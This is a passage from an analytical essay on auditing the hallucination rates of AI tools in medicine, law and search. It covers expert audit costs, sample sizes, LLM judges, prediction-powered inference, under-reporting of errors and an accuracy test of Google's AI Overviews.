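A bigger problem is that doctors don't need help with the questions they can already answer. Those questions tend to concern common conditions, which have plenty of text for a model to learn from and plenty of literature for a RAG system to find. Kalai and colleagues predict more errors on facts that rarely appear in the training text. Suppose a tool is wrong on 2% of common questions and 15% of rare ones. A doctor who tests it on 20 common questions has a two in three chance of seeing no errors, and learns nothing about the error rate on rare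 questions.

The method works better when the later questions resemble the test questions. A cardiologist who has checked a tool on drug doses for heart failure has some reason to trust it on another heart drug, but much less on a skin rash. OpenEvidence's rank, for instance, changed sharply between the two kinds of clinical problem that Zhao and colleagues tested. Jeff Tangney, who runs its competitor Doximity, told Palmer that specialists who use these tools daily see them make mistakes. A family doctor who asked the same questions might not notice the errors.

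Knowing the answer also doesn't help users notice that it is misgrounded. A doctor who recognises a recommendation as correct has little reason to open the paper cited beside it, and may come to trust citations without ever checking one.

Early success can also make people worse at noticing later errors. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

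| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These radiologists were working in their own field, with the image in front of them. Experience helped a good deal, as Nadler would expect, but even the very experienced ones got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from the ten correct suggestions, because the right and wrong suggestions it compares both came after those ten. The suggestions were also simulated, and doctors might lose trust sooner in a real product that was wrong 30% of the time.

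Doctors can also trust a tool too little. The NOHARM study randomly assigned doctors to use GPT-5.4, conventional resources or a tool of their choice. Palmer reports that the doctors who used AI did better on the safety test, but by less than they could have, because they often ignored its good advice. This suggests that using these tools doesn't reliably teach doctors when to trust them.

A doctor could improve on Nadler's method by also checking a random sample of the tool's answers to unfamiliar questions, either by reading the cited sources or by asking a specialist. The sample would have to be random because checking only suspicious answers would miss the plausible errors. This would be a small expert audit, and it would take far longer than asking questions with known answers.

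## What an audit costs and how large it must be

Checking AI answers properly takes a lot of expert time, but few studies report how much. Magesh and colleagues call their audit of legal tools "expensive and time-consuming". They stopped at 202 questions because vendors restricted access to the products and a person had to read every answer and its citations.

Lu, Sattler and colleagues (2022) did count the hours their hospital audit took, though they tested a simpler kind of AI. In *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*, they checked two programs that predict which patients will die within about a year, so that doctors can discuss their wishes with them in time. The audit took 115 person-hours, or about three weeks of full-time work for one person, spread over eight to ten months. The team probably spent most of those months waiting for data and for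 busy doctors. Grading was quick because doctors only had to say whether a patient's death within a year or two would surprise them.

Grading long pieces of AI writing takes far longer. For OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues had professionals compare AI models' work with human experts' work on 220 tasks, and each comparison took over an hour on average. They collected nine comparisons per task, or 1,980 for each model, which is about a year of full-time work at an hour each. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives averages of 109 minutes for grading and 404 minutes for an expert to do the task, so grading took about a quarter as long.

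The doctors in Feng's study of OpenEvidence often needed only about two minutes per comparison, but grading can be that quick only if the auditor doesn't ask graders to open the sources.

### An example budget

The budget below is arithmetic from assumed times, not a record of a real audit. It covers 200 legal questions put to three products.

| Step | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Write the questions and establish the answers | 1 hour per question | 200 |
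| Enter the questions by hand and save the answers | 3 minutes per answer | 30 |
| Grade 600 answers | 30 minutes per answer | 300 |
| Grade a quarter of them again | 30 minutes per answer | 75 |
| Total | | 605 |

If lawyers cost $150 an hour and data entry costs $30, the audit costs about $87,000. Repeating it after a product update costs about $57,000, because the questions are already written. If a vendor updates its product four times a year, the repeats would cost about $228,000 a year, far more than the original audit.

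Repeating an audit also requires getting the same graders back. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of language models on management decisions, warns that different graders would produce different numbers, and that adding new models is infeasible once the organisation loses access to its experts. New graders could regrade some of the old answers, which would at least show whether they are stricter than the original graders.

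Auditors can save money on second grading by giving each grader a similar mix of answers. In *Place Matters* (2025), a study of legal hallucinations, two lawyers each graded an equal portion of the answers, with the same mix of places, legal issues and AI models. If one lawyer was stricter, that affected every model's results about equally. But auditors cannot measure how often graders disagree unless more than one person grades the same answers.

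Less qualified graders are cheaper, but they may make more mistakes. *Med-HEAL* (2026) compared three medical students' judgments of AI answers with an agreed standard. The two who had finished their core clinical training were right 89% and 87% of the time, and the first-year student was right 80% of the time. Three students are too few to show how much training improves accuracy.

### How many answers are enough

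The 95% margin of error for a rate *p*, measured on *n* answers, is approximately

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

For Lexis+ AI, with a hallucination rate of 17% on 202 questions, the margin is about 5 percentage points, so the rate on questions of that kind is probably between 12% and 22%. Solving the formula for *n* gives the sample an auditor needs:

| Hallucination rate | Margin wanted | Answers to grade |
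|---|---|---|
| 17% | ±5 points | 220 |
| 17% | ±2.5 points | 870 |
| 17% | ±1 point | 5,400 |
| 5% | ±1 point | 1,800 |
| 1% | ±0.5 points | 1,500 |
| 0.1% | ±0.05 points | 15,000 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many answers. Rare errors also need large samples, because a margin of 5 points is too wide to distinguish a 1% rate from a 3% rate.

Comparing products can take even more answers. The Stanford audit's 202 questions were enough to distinguish Lexis+ AI's 17% hallucination rate from the 33% rate of Westlaw's tool. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 12% and 17%, an auditor would need about 770 answers from each product, or somewhat fewer if both products answer the same questions.

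These figures are valid only if each answer is independent of the others. The NOHARM test's 1,100 questions were 100 cases in 11 versions each, and a product that fails one version of a case will often fail the others. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of versions and ρ is the correlation between their results. If ρ were 0.5, the 1,100 answers would provide about as much information as 180 independent ones.

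### Proving that errors are very rare

An audit that finds no errors doesn't show that the rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* answers is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit of about 3 ÷ *n*. After 300 answers without an error, an auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%.

Verifying Pieces Technologies' claim of fewer than 1 severe hallucination in 100,000 would require checking about 300,000 summaries and finding no severe errors. At ten minutes per summary, that would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work for one person.

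Even a product that met the claim would probably fail the test. If its true rate were 1 severe error in 200,000 summaries, a sample of 300,000 would contain 1.5 severe errors on average and have only a 22% chance of containing none. A single error raises the upper limit to about 4.7 ÷ *n*, so the auditor would need about 470,000 summaries in total.

Buyers can also use the rule in reverse. A vendor that claims a rate below 0.1% should be able to produce at least 3,000 checked outputs, and a buyer can ask who checked them.

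### Sampling more where errors are likely

Stratified sampling lets auditors estimate error rates more precisely with the same number of expert grades. They divide the answers into groups before grading, sample more heavily from the groups where errors are common, and weight each group by its share of actual use.

Suppose 80% of a legal tool's questions are routine, with a hallucination rate of 2%, and 20% are difficult, with a rate of 20%. The overall rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20% = 5.6%. If experts grade 230 routine answers and 170 difficult ones, the margin of error is about 1.9 points. A simple random sample would need about 570 answers to match it.

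The weighting is easy to get wrong. Dividing the errors by 400 without weighting the groups would give a rate of almost 10%, because the sample contains so many difficult questions. The auditor also has to know how common each group is. If 95% of the questions were actually routine, the true rate would be 2.9%, about half the auditor's estimate. For most products, only the vendor has the records needed to determine how common each group is.

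### Letting a language model screen the answers

An LLM judge can sort the answers into groups after the product has written them. The judge reads everything, and experts then grade a random sample of the answers it flagged and another of those it passed. They should not know which is which, because a flag could influence their verdict. Here is an invented example with 10,000 answers:

| Judge's verdict | Answers | Graded by experts | Hallucinations found | Estimated total |
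|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,400 | 200 | 60 | 420 |
| Passed | 8,600 | 200 | 2 | 86 |
| Total | 10,000 | 400 | 62 | 506 |

The estimated rate is 5.1%, with a margin of about 1.5 points. Grading 400 answers at random would give a margin of about 2.1.

If experts check only the flagged answers, where they find 30 times as many errors, the audit will miss every hallucination that the judge missed, which in this example is about one in six. The number of missed hallucinations is also the hardest to estimate. Each of the two found among the passed answers represents 43 others, and finding 2 in 200 is compatible with anywhere from about 10 to 300 among all the passed answers.

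Adding AI judges is a poor substitute for checking the passed answers, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that majority voting barely improved accuracy for this reason. In one test, the majority of five votes from a small model was right 48.2% of the time, compared with 46.3% for a single vote. That model was a poor judge, but a good judge can also repeat the same mistake across votes.

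A judge can also save expert time by pointing to the suspicious passage. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) required two language models to copy out the exact words they considered hallucinated and give a reason. This could spare an expert from rereading a long document. But reading the reason could lead the expert to a wrong verdict, so showing only the passage would be safer.

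### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a general way to combine a few expert grades with many automated ones. Experts grade *n* answers chosen at random, and the judge grades those as well as *N* others. Counting a hallucination as 1 and a good answer as 0, the estimated rate is

(average of the judge's grades on the *N* answers) − (average of the judge's grade minus the expert's grade on the *n* answers)

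The second term, called the rectifier, measures the error in the judge's total. Suppose experts find 52 hallucinations in 400 answers, or 13%. The judge flags 72 of the same answers, with 28 false alarms and 8 misses, so it overstates the rate by 20 in 400, or 5 percentage points. On 10,000 other answers, it flags 17%. The estimate is 17% − 5% = 12%.

The 95% margin is

1.96 × √(variance of the differences ÷ *n* + variance of the judge's grades ÷ *N*)

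Since *N* is large, the first term matters most. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* derives the variance in that term for a yes-or-no judge. It works out to the share of answers the judge gets wrong minus the square of the judge's bias. Here that is 0.09 − 0.05² = 0.0875.

| Method | Margin | Expert grades needed for the same margin without a judge |
|---|---|---|
| 400 expert grades alone | ±3.3 points | 400 |
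| With the judge | ±3.0 points | 490 |
| With the judge at its best weight | ±2.5 points | 700 |
| With a better judge (8 false alarms, 4 misses) | ±1.8 points | 1,300 |

The first judge grades 91% of answers correctly, yet its 10,000 extra grades are worth only about 90 expert ones. The third row uses *PPI++* (2023), which refines the original method by adjusting the weight given to the judge's grades, from 0, which ignores them, to 1, which matches the original method. The best weight in this example is about 0.56.

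*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) emphasises that a bad judge does not invalidate the result, though it may not improve its precision. With the original method, a bad judge can even make the result less precise. If a product hallucinates in 1% of its answers and the judge is wrong on 5%, mostly through false alarms, that method's margin of error is more than twice what the experts' ratings alone would give.

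Applications to language models have run into this problem. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) used GPT-5.2 to predict which of two chatbot answers people had preferred, and it was right 68.34% of the time. If a judge that weak makes its mistakes evenly in both directions, the original method gives a wider margin of error than the human votes alone. The paper therefore trains a second model to predict where GPT-5.2 will agree with people, and uses that model to filter the predictions.

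### When the correction goes wrong

Prediction-powered inference requires experts to grade a random sample of the answers under audit. Lee and colleagues show that it becomes biased if the graded answers have a different hallucination rate from the answers under audit. For example, a judge that catches 85% of hallucinations and passes 90% of good answers will flag 47.5% of a test set that is half hallucinations, which is 2.5 points too low. The same judge will flag about 14% of the answers from a product whose true rate is 5%. Prediction-powered inference would add the 2.5 points from the test set and estimate a rate of about 16%, more than three times the true rate. The Rogan and Gladen correction would give 5%.

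Auditors also must not improve the judge's instructions using the same answers that measure its mistakes, because the judge would do better on those answers than on the rest and the correction would be wrong. They cannot freely choose which answers to grade next based on results so far, either. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most of these methods assume a sampling plan that does not depend on earlier results, though newer versions allow for it.

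Sometimes experts should simply grade the answers themselves. Lee and colleagues compare their own use of the Rogan and Gladen correction with spending the same number of expert grades directly on the product's answers. If the judge is equally accurate on good and hallucinated answers, and the experts grade a large random sample, their formula implies the following minimum accuracy for the judge to be worth using:

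| True hallucination rate | Accuracy the judge needs |
|---|---|
| 20% | 89% |
| 5% | 96% |
| 1% | 99% |

A safer product requires a better AI judge. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and none was good enough to beat human grading alone. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on another test, AlpacaEval, so whether a judge qualifies also depends on the task.

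All of these methods also need thousands of answers, which can be collected quickly only through an API. Entering 10,000 questions by hand, at three minutes each, would take 500 hours. Auditors without API access, like the NYU team, would do better to use that time for more expert grading.

### Who pays

Vendors have the money, API access and real user questions that an audit needs. They can also publish results that do not flatter them. In GDPval, which OpenAI ran and paid for, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, from its competitor Anthropic. But outsiders cannot tell how many unfavourable tests a company has not published. According to Palmer, Doximity has specialists review a subset of its AI's answers through a programme called PeerCheck. PeerCheck could produce an audited hallucination rate for real use if Doximity chose the subset at random and published every result.

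A vendor can influence a study without funding it, because API access saves researchers so much work. Nadler told Palmer that OpenEvidence will grant access case by case, if it can be "very vocal about giving them notes" on how to run the test. Some of that advice may be good, since a vendor knows its product, but researchers who need API access for their next study have a reason to accept bad advice too.

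Academic researchers have less money but usually more freedom to publish. Ontario's auditor general also published damaging findings, so Ethan Goh, whose network ran the NOHARM test, overstated the case when he told Palmer that only unaffiliated researchers can say these tools may cause harm. But public money doesn't guarantee an adequate sample, since Ontario used only two recordings per product.

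Buyers have the strongest interest in an accurate answer, but they are not always neutral. Lu and colleagues work at Stanford, whose hospital was choosing between a model from the software company Epic and one that Stanford had developed. Budgets are a more common obstacle. In *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money* (2025), a KFF Health News article reprinted by Naked Capitalism, experts suggest having AI monitor other AI but concede that this would cost hospitals even more. Nigam Shah, one of the Stanford auditors, asks how many more people will be needed.

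Each hospital would pay far less if hospitals shared the work. Doximity says that 150 health systems use its AI tools. If an audit of such tools cost the same as the legal example, with four repeats a year, the total would be about $316,000, or $2,100 per health system. The hospitals could require in their contracts that an outside group choose the questions and graders and publish the results, whatever they are.

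## From an audited sample to the errors nobody noticed

A company that sells an AI product can count its complaints. That count depends on how often the product is wrong, how often users notice, and how often those who notice report it:

reported rate = true rate × detection probability × reporting probability

The true rate is the share of all answers that contain a hallucination. Suppose a legal research tool hallucinates in 17% of its answers, as two of the products in the Stanford audit did. Its users notice a third of the hallucinations and report one in ten of those they notice. The reported rate is

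0.17 × 1/3 × 1/10 ≈ 0.0057

or about 0.6%. In 10,000 answers there are 1,700 hallucinations, of which users notice about 567 and report about 57. Nobody notices the other 1,133.

The detection probability in this example comes from the 20 doctors who caught a third of the planted errors in drafted messages, and the reporting probability is invented. Lawyers checking legal research may catch a very different share, so the example only illustrates the method. A real estimate would need a detection probability measured on lawyers who use the product.

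### Working back from complaints

A company that knows its reported rate can turn the relation around:

true rate = reported rate ÷ (detection probability × reporting probability)

The answer depends heavily on the two probabilities. All three rows below start from the same 57 reports in 10,000 answers:

| Detection probability | Reporting probability | True rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/5 | 6% |
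| 1/3 | 1/10 | 17% |
| 1/5 | 1/20 | 57% |

None of these probabilities is absurd, yet the highest true rate calculated from them is ten times the lowest. Collecting more complaints would barely narrow this range, because chance variation in the 57 reports would move the middle estimate only between about 13% and 22%, and the rest of the uncertainty comes from the probabilities. A change in the number of complaints is just as hard to interpret, since a more visible feedback button could double that number without any change in the product.

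Averages also conceal large differences between types of error. Here is an invented breakdown of the same 17%:

| Type of error | Share of answers | Noticed | Reported if noticed | Reports per 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case | 3% | 90% | 30% | 81 |
| Misread case | 14% | 20% | 5% | 14 |

Invented cases make up 18% of the hallucinations but 85% of the complaints. If the vendor eliminated them, complaints would fall by 85%, while the hallucination rate would fall only from 17% to 14%.

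### What hospitals missed

Hospitals have long relied on staff to report when medical care injures a patient. Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, tested how well this works. They randomly sampled 795 patient records from three large US hospitals, all with well-established safety programmes. Trained reviewers searched each record for "triggers", such as an abnormal laboratory result or an antidote, and checked whether care had injured the patient. Doctors then confirmed the findings. The team compared the results with the hospitals' voluntary reports and with an automated scan of the codes assigned at discharge.

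| Method | Injuries found | Deaths among them |
|---|---|---|
| Record review | 354 | 4 |
| Automated scan of codes | 35 | 4 |
| Voluntary reports | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 393 | 8 |

Staff had reported about 1% of the injuries and none of the eight deaths, so even a very serious event may go unreported.

The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, which developed the trigger method of record review, partly funded the study, and all the authors had ties to it. But at one hospital, a local team separately reviewed the same patients' full records. Measured against that fuller review, the trigger method identified 94.9% of the injured patients, and voluntary reporting identified none. Eggenschwiler, Rutjes and colleagues (2022), in *Variation in detected adverse events using trigger tools*, note that published injury rates vary widely. Reviewers can also miss injuries that nobody wrote down, so the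 "true" rate in such a comparison is still an estimate.

*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, a report by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services, found a less extreme gap among patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. Hospitals' reporting systems captured about 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients discharged in October 2008. According to administrators, staff did not perceive 61% of the events as reportable, and they failed to report another 25% that were of a kind they commonly reported.

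These figures allow a rough version of the reporting relation with real data. Staff would have considered 39% of the events reportable, and they reported 14 ÷ 39 ≈ 36% of those:

0.39 × 0.36 ≈ 0.14

Staff may have seen many of the other events and taken them for normal complications, so the 39% is not quite a detection probability. Still, for most of the unreported events, nobody thought there was anything to report, so encouraging staff to report more of the harm they recognise would not have produced those reports.

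The inspector general later repeated the exercise with patients discharged in October 2018. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that 49% of 266 harmful events were absent from the hospitals' systems, and the status of another 16% was unclear. Staff had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm. HHS OIG adds that hospitals often defined harm narrowly.

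Of the 94 events that hospitals captured, federal or state rules required them to report 15 to outside authorities, and they reported 5, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*. An official who saw only those reports would know about 5 of the 266 events.

The share of events captured ranges from 1% in Classen's study to about a third in the latest federal one. A 2016 review by Hibbert and colleagues, cited in *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool*, put it at about 4%. The studies used different hospitals and definitions, which makes it difficult to apply one study's figure elsewhere. A hospital with ten reports would estimate about 1,000 injuries using Classen's figure and about 30 using the federal one.

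An AI vendor could use the hospitals' method instead of borrowing their figures. Experts would audit a random sample of answers that customers had received, and the vendor would check how many of the hallucinations they found customers had reported. If the experts found 170 hallucinations in 1,000 answers and customers had reported 6 of them, the estimated probability that a customer both noticed and reported a hallucination would be about 3.5%. With only 6 reports, the real figure could be anywhere from about 1% to 8%, but the estimate would be based on the vendor's own product and customers.

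### From the audited questions to everyday use

An expert audit measures the error rate without relying on complaints. The number of unnoticed errors is then

answers in use × true rate × (1 − detection probability)

and the reporting probability drops out. But the audited rate applies to the auditor's questions, which are rarely the mix that customers ask. If the auditor knows the real mix, reweighting the categories can correct for this, as in stratified sampling.

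The table applies this to Westlaw's tool, with an invented law firm whose lawyers mostly ask general questions and look up simple facts:

| Type of question | Hallucination rate | Share of the audit | Share at the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 34% | 40% | 50% |
| Specific to a place or time | 41% | 35% | 15% |
| False premise | 23% | 11% | 5% |
| Factual recall | 17% | 15% | 30% |
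| Overall rate | | 33% | 29% |

Even if the firm has no idea what its lawyers ask, the overall rate must be between 17% and 41%, because an average of the four rates cannot fall below the lowest or rise above the highest. If the firm is sure that at most 20% of its questions are factual recall and at most 5% contain a false premise, the lower limit rises to 30%.

The limits hold only if the four categories cover everything the lawyers ask. Suppose 10% of their requests are for something the audit never tested, such as drafting a contract clause. The error rate on those could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the overall range widens to between 15% and 47%.

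The audit's rates also have to hold at the firm, which is harder to check. Thomson Reuters' own tests imply an error rate of around 10%, which is below the lower limit but could still be right if customers ask easier questions within each category than Magesh and colleagues did. The lower limit is also uncertain because it comes from 5 hallucinations in 30 answers, which is compatible with a true rate of about 6%.

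### Errors that both graders missed

Reweighting cannot recover errors that the graders missed. Biologists have a similar problem when they count animals they cannot all see. They catch and mark some, release them, and estimate the total from the share of a second catch that carries marks. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* describes the same calculation for defects that software inspectors find. The calculation also works for two people grading AI answers.

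Suppose two graders separately read the same answers. The first finds 30 errors and the second finds 24, of which 18 are the same. Together they have found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different errors. The second grader found 18 of the first grader's 30, or 60%. If she finds 60% of all errors, then her 24 must be 60% of the total:

total errors = 30 × 24 ÷ 18 = 40

So both graders missed about 4.

This estimate assumes that the graders work independently and that every error is equally easy for a given grader to find. Misread court decisions are much harder to find than invented ones, and that makes the estimate too low. The next table has the same totals for each grader, but 65 errors:

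| Type of error | Actual number | First grader | Second grader | Found by both | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to find | 25 | 22 | 19 | 17 | 1 |
| Hard to find | 40 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 28 |
| Total | 65 | 30 | 24 | 18 | 29 |

The graders overlap heavily because they both find the easy errors. Under the formula, a large overlap means they have found nearly everything, so the result is again 40, which implies that they missed 4 errors when they actually missed 29.

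Applying the formula to each type separately would fix this in principle, since 8 × 5 ÷ 1 = 40 for the hard errors. But that estimate depends on a single error that both graders found. If they had both found two of the same errors, the estimate would have been 20.

Software researchers have seen this bias in practice. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* compared estimates with the actual number of defects and found that the estimates tended to be too low, especially with fewer than four inspectors. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found underestimates, and improved them with a correction based on past experience. El Emam and Laitenberger noted that researchers had done little to evaluate the method with two inspectors, which is as many as most AI audits could afford.

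The estimate can also be too high when one grader mainly checks citations and the other mainly reads the opinions, because they will find different errors and overlap very little. False alarms have the same effect, because they add to one grader's count but rarely to the overlap. The graders should go through their findings together afterwards and remove anything they agree is not an error. Any remaining disagreement about whether something is an error is a problem with the rubric, which this formula cannot fix.

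With those precautions, an auditor can reasonably treat 40 as a minimum.

### Google's AI Overviews and five trillion searches

The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI start-up, to test the accuracy of AI Overviews, the AI-written answers at the top of Google's search results. It published the results in April 2026 (the article also appears in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*). Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had moved to a newer model, Gemini 3. The answers were accurate 85% of the time in October and 91% in February. Since Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, the Times concluded that AI Overviews were giving tens of millions of wrong answers every hour.

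The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions that OpenAI wrote for testing language models. If Oumi graded an answer to all 4,326, the margin of error is below one percentage point, but only for questions like these. Ned Adriance, a Google spokesperson, objected that the test "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google". A larger sample of SimpleQA questions would not resolve that objection. Many people search for a shop's opening hours or the name of a website, and Google may do better on those, but it may do worse on some questions with no simple answer. Only Google has the records needed to reweight the result to match real searches, and its reply, as the Times reported it, did not include an error rate for them.

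Google also said that SimpleQA contained wrong answers. Oumi replied that Gemini models score within about 3% of their SimpleQA results on Google's corrected version. This largely answers the complaint, but the corrected version's questions are no more typical, because it consists of about a quarter of the original questions.

How Oumi collected the answers may also matter. When a search produced no Overview, its software retried several times. Oumi then analysed only Overviews whose citations led to passages it could locate, so it may have graded fewer than 4,326.

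A language model judged whether each answer was correct. Oumi calls it GPT-5 in one place and GPT-4 in another, and says people checked a small sample of its decisions. Even a few mistakes by the judge could matter at this error rate. If it wrongly rejected 3% of correct answers and caught every wrong one, a measured error rate of 9% would mean a true rate of about 6%. Oumi says it took the judges' error rates into account, but it reports them only for a different judge, which checked whether the sources supported the answers.

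Other choices lowered the error rate. The accuracy judge checked only the fact the question asked for, so an Overview with the right date and a false statement in the next sentence counted as accurate. Oumi assessed sources separately and found that only 39% of the February Overviews were both correct and fully supported by the pages they cited. If every unsupported answer counts as misgrounded, the hallucination rate rises from 9% to 61%. That is probably too high, because Oumi checked the answers only against the passages Google linked to, and the support may sometimes have been elsewhere on the page.

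Five trillion searches a year is about 571 million an hour, and 9% of that is 51 million, which matches the article's "tens of millions". This calculation also assumes that every search produces an Overview, but some don't. *Google AI Overviews* (Chandler, 2026) gives a total of 225 billion wrong answers a year, which is half of 9% of all searches. Chandler seems to have assumed that half of searches produce an Overview.

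| Searches with an Overview | Error rate on real searches | Wrong answers per hour |
|---|---|---|
| All | 9% | 51 million |
| Half | 9% | 26 million |
| Half | 2% | 6 million |

The 2% is an invented figure, used to show what would happen if real searches were much easier than SimpleQA. The exact totals are therefore uncertain, as *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) also cautions. It is much safer to conclude that, if half of searches produce an Overview, Google makes more than a million errors an hour unless its error rate on real searches is below 0.35%.

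These totals don't measure how many errors went unnoticed, because the test did not involve users. Some errors are easy to catch. When Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, searched for the date of the wrestler Hulk Hogan's death, the Overview stated that there were no credible reports that Hogan was dead, just above a headline about his death. But another Overview dated the opening of the Bob Marley museum to 1987, a year too late. One of its three sources did not mention the opening, another was vague, and the third gave both years. A reader who followed all three links might still not have noticed the mistake.

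### Errors and harm

The wrong date for the museum would probably harm nobody, while a wrong drug dose could kill someone. An error count treats them alike. The amount of harm depends on how many people act on the unnoticed errors and what happens when they do:

harm = unnoticed errors × share that people act on × average damage when they do

The last two factors may be even harder to estimate than the detection probability. If one wrong Overview in 10,000 led to serious harm, 26 million wrong Overviews an hour would harm 2,600 people an hour. At one in a million, they would harm 26. The Oumi test cannot distinguish between these two rates.

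A hospital's ratio of reported to unreported injuries is very weak evidence of how much harm an AI product's unnoticed errors cause, because the hospital studies counted injuries, while AI auditors usually count false statements without knowing whether anyone was hurt. Classen and colleagues graded injuries from temporary harm to death and did not assess whether they were preventable.

How often people would have been misled without the product also matters. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that the test did not examine whether ordinary search results would have given users better answers. If those results would have misled users on 12% of the same questions, Overviews that are wrong 9% of the time would be an improvement, despite their millions of errors. If the ordinary results would have misled users on only 3%, the Overviews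 would triple the number of mistakes.

Measuring harm would require following the errors after the audit. A law firm could take a random sample of its research assistant's answers, have experts find the hallucinations, and then check its own files to see which ones reached a client or a court. It could do the same for a sample of research its lawyers did without AI.
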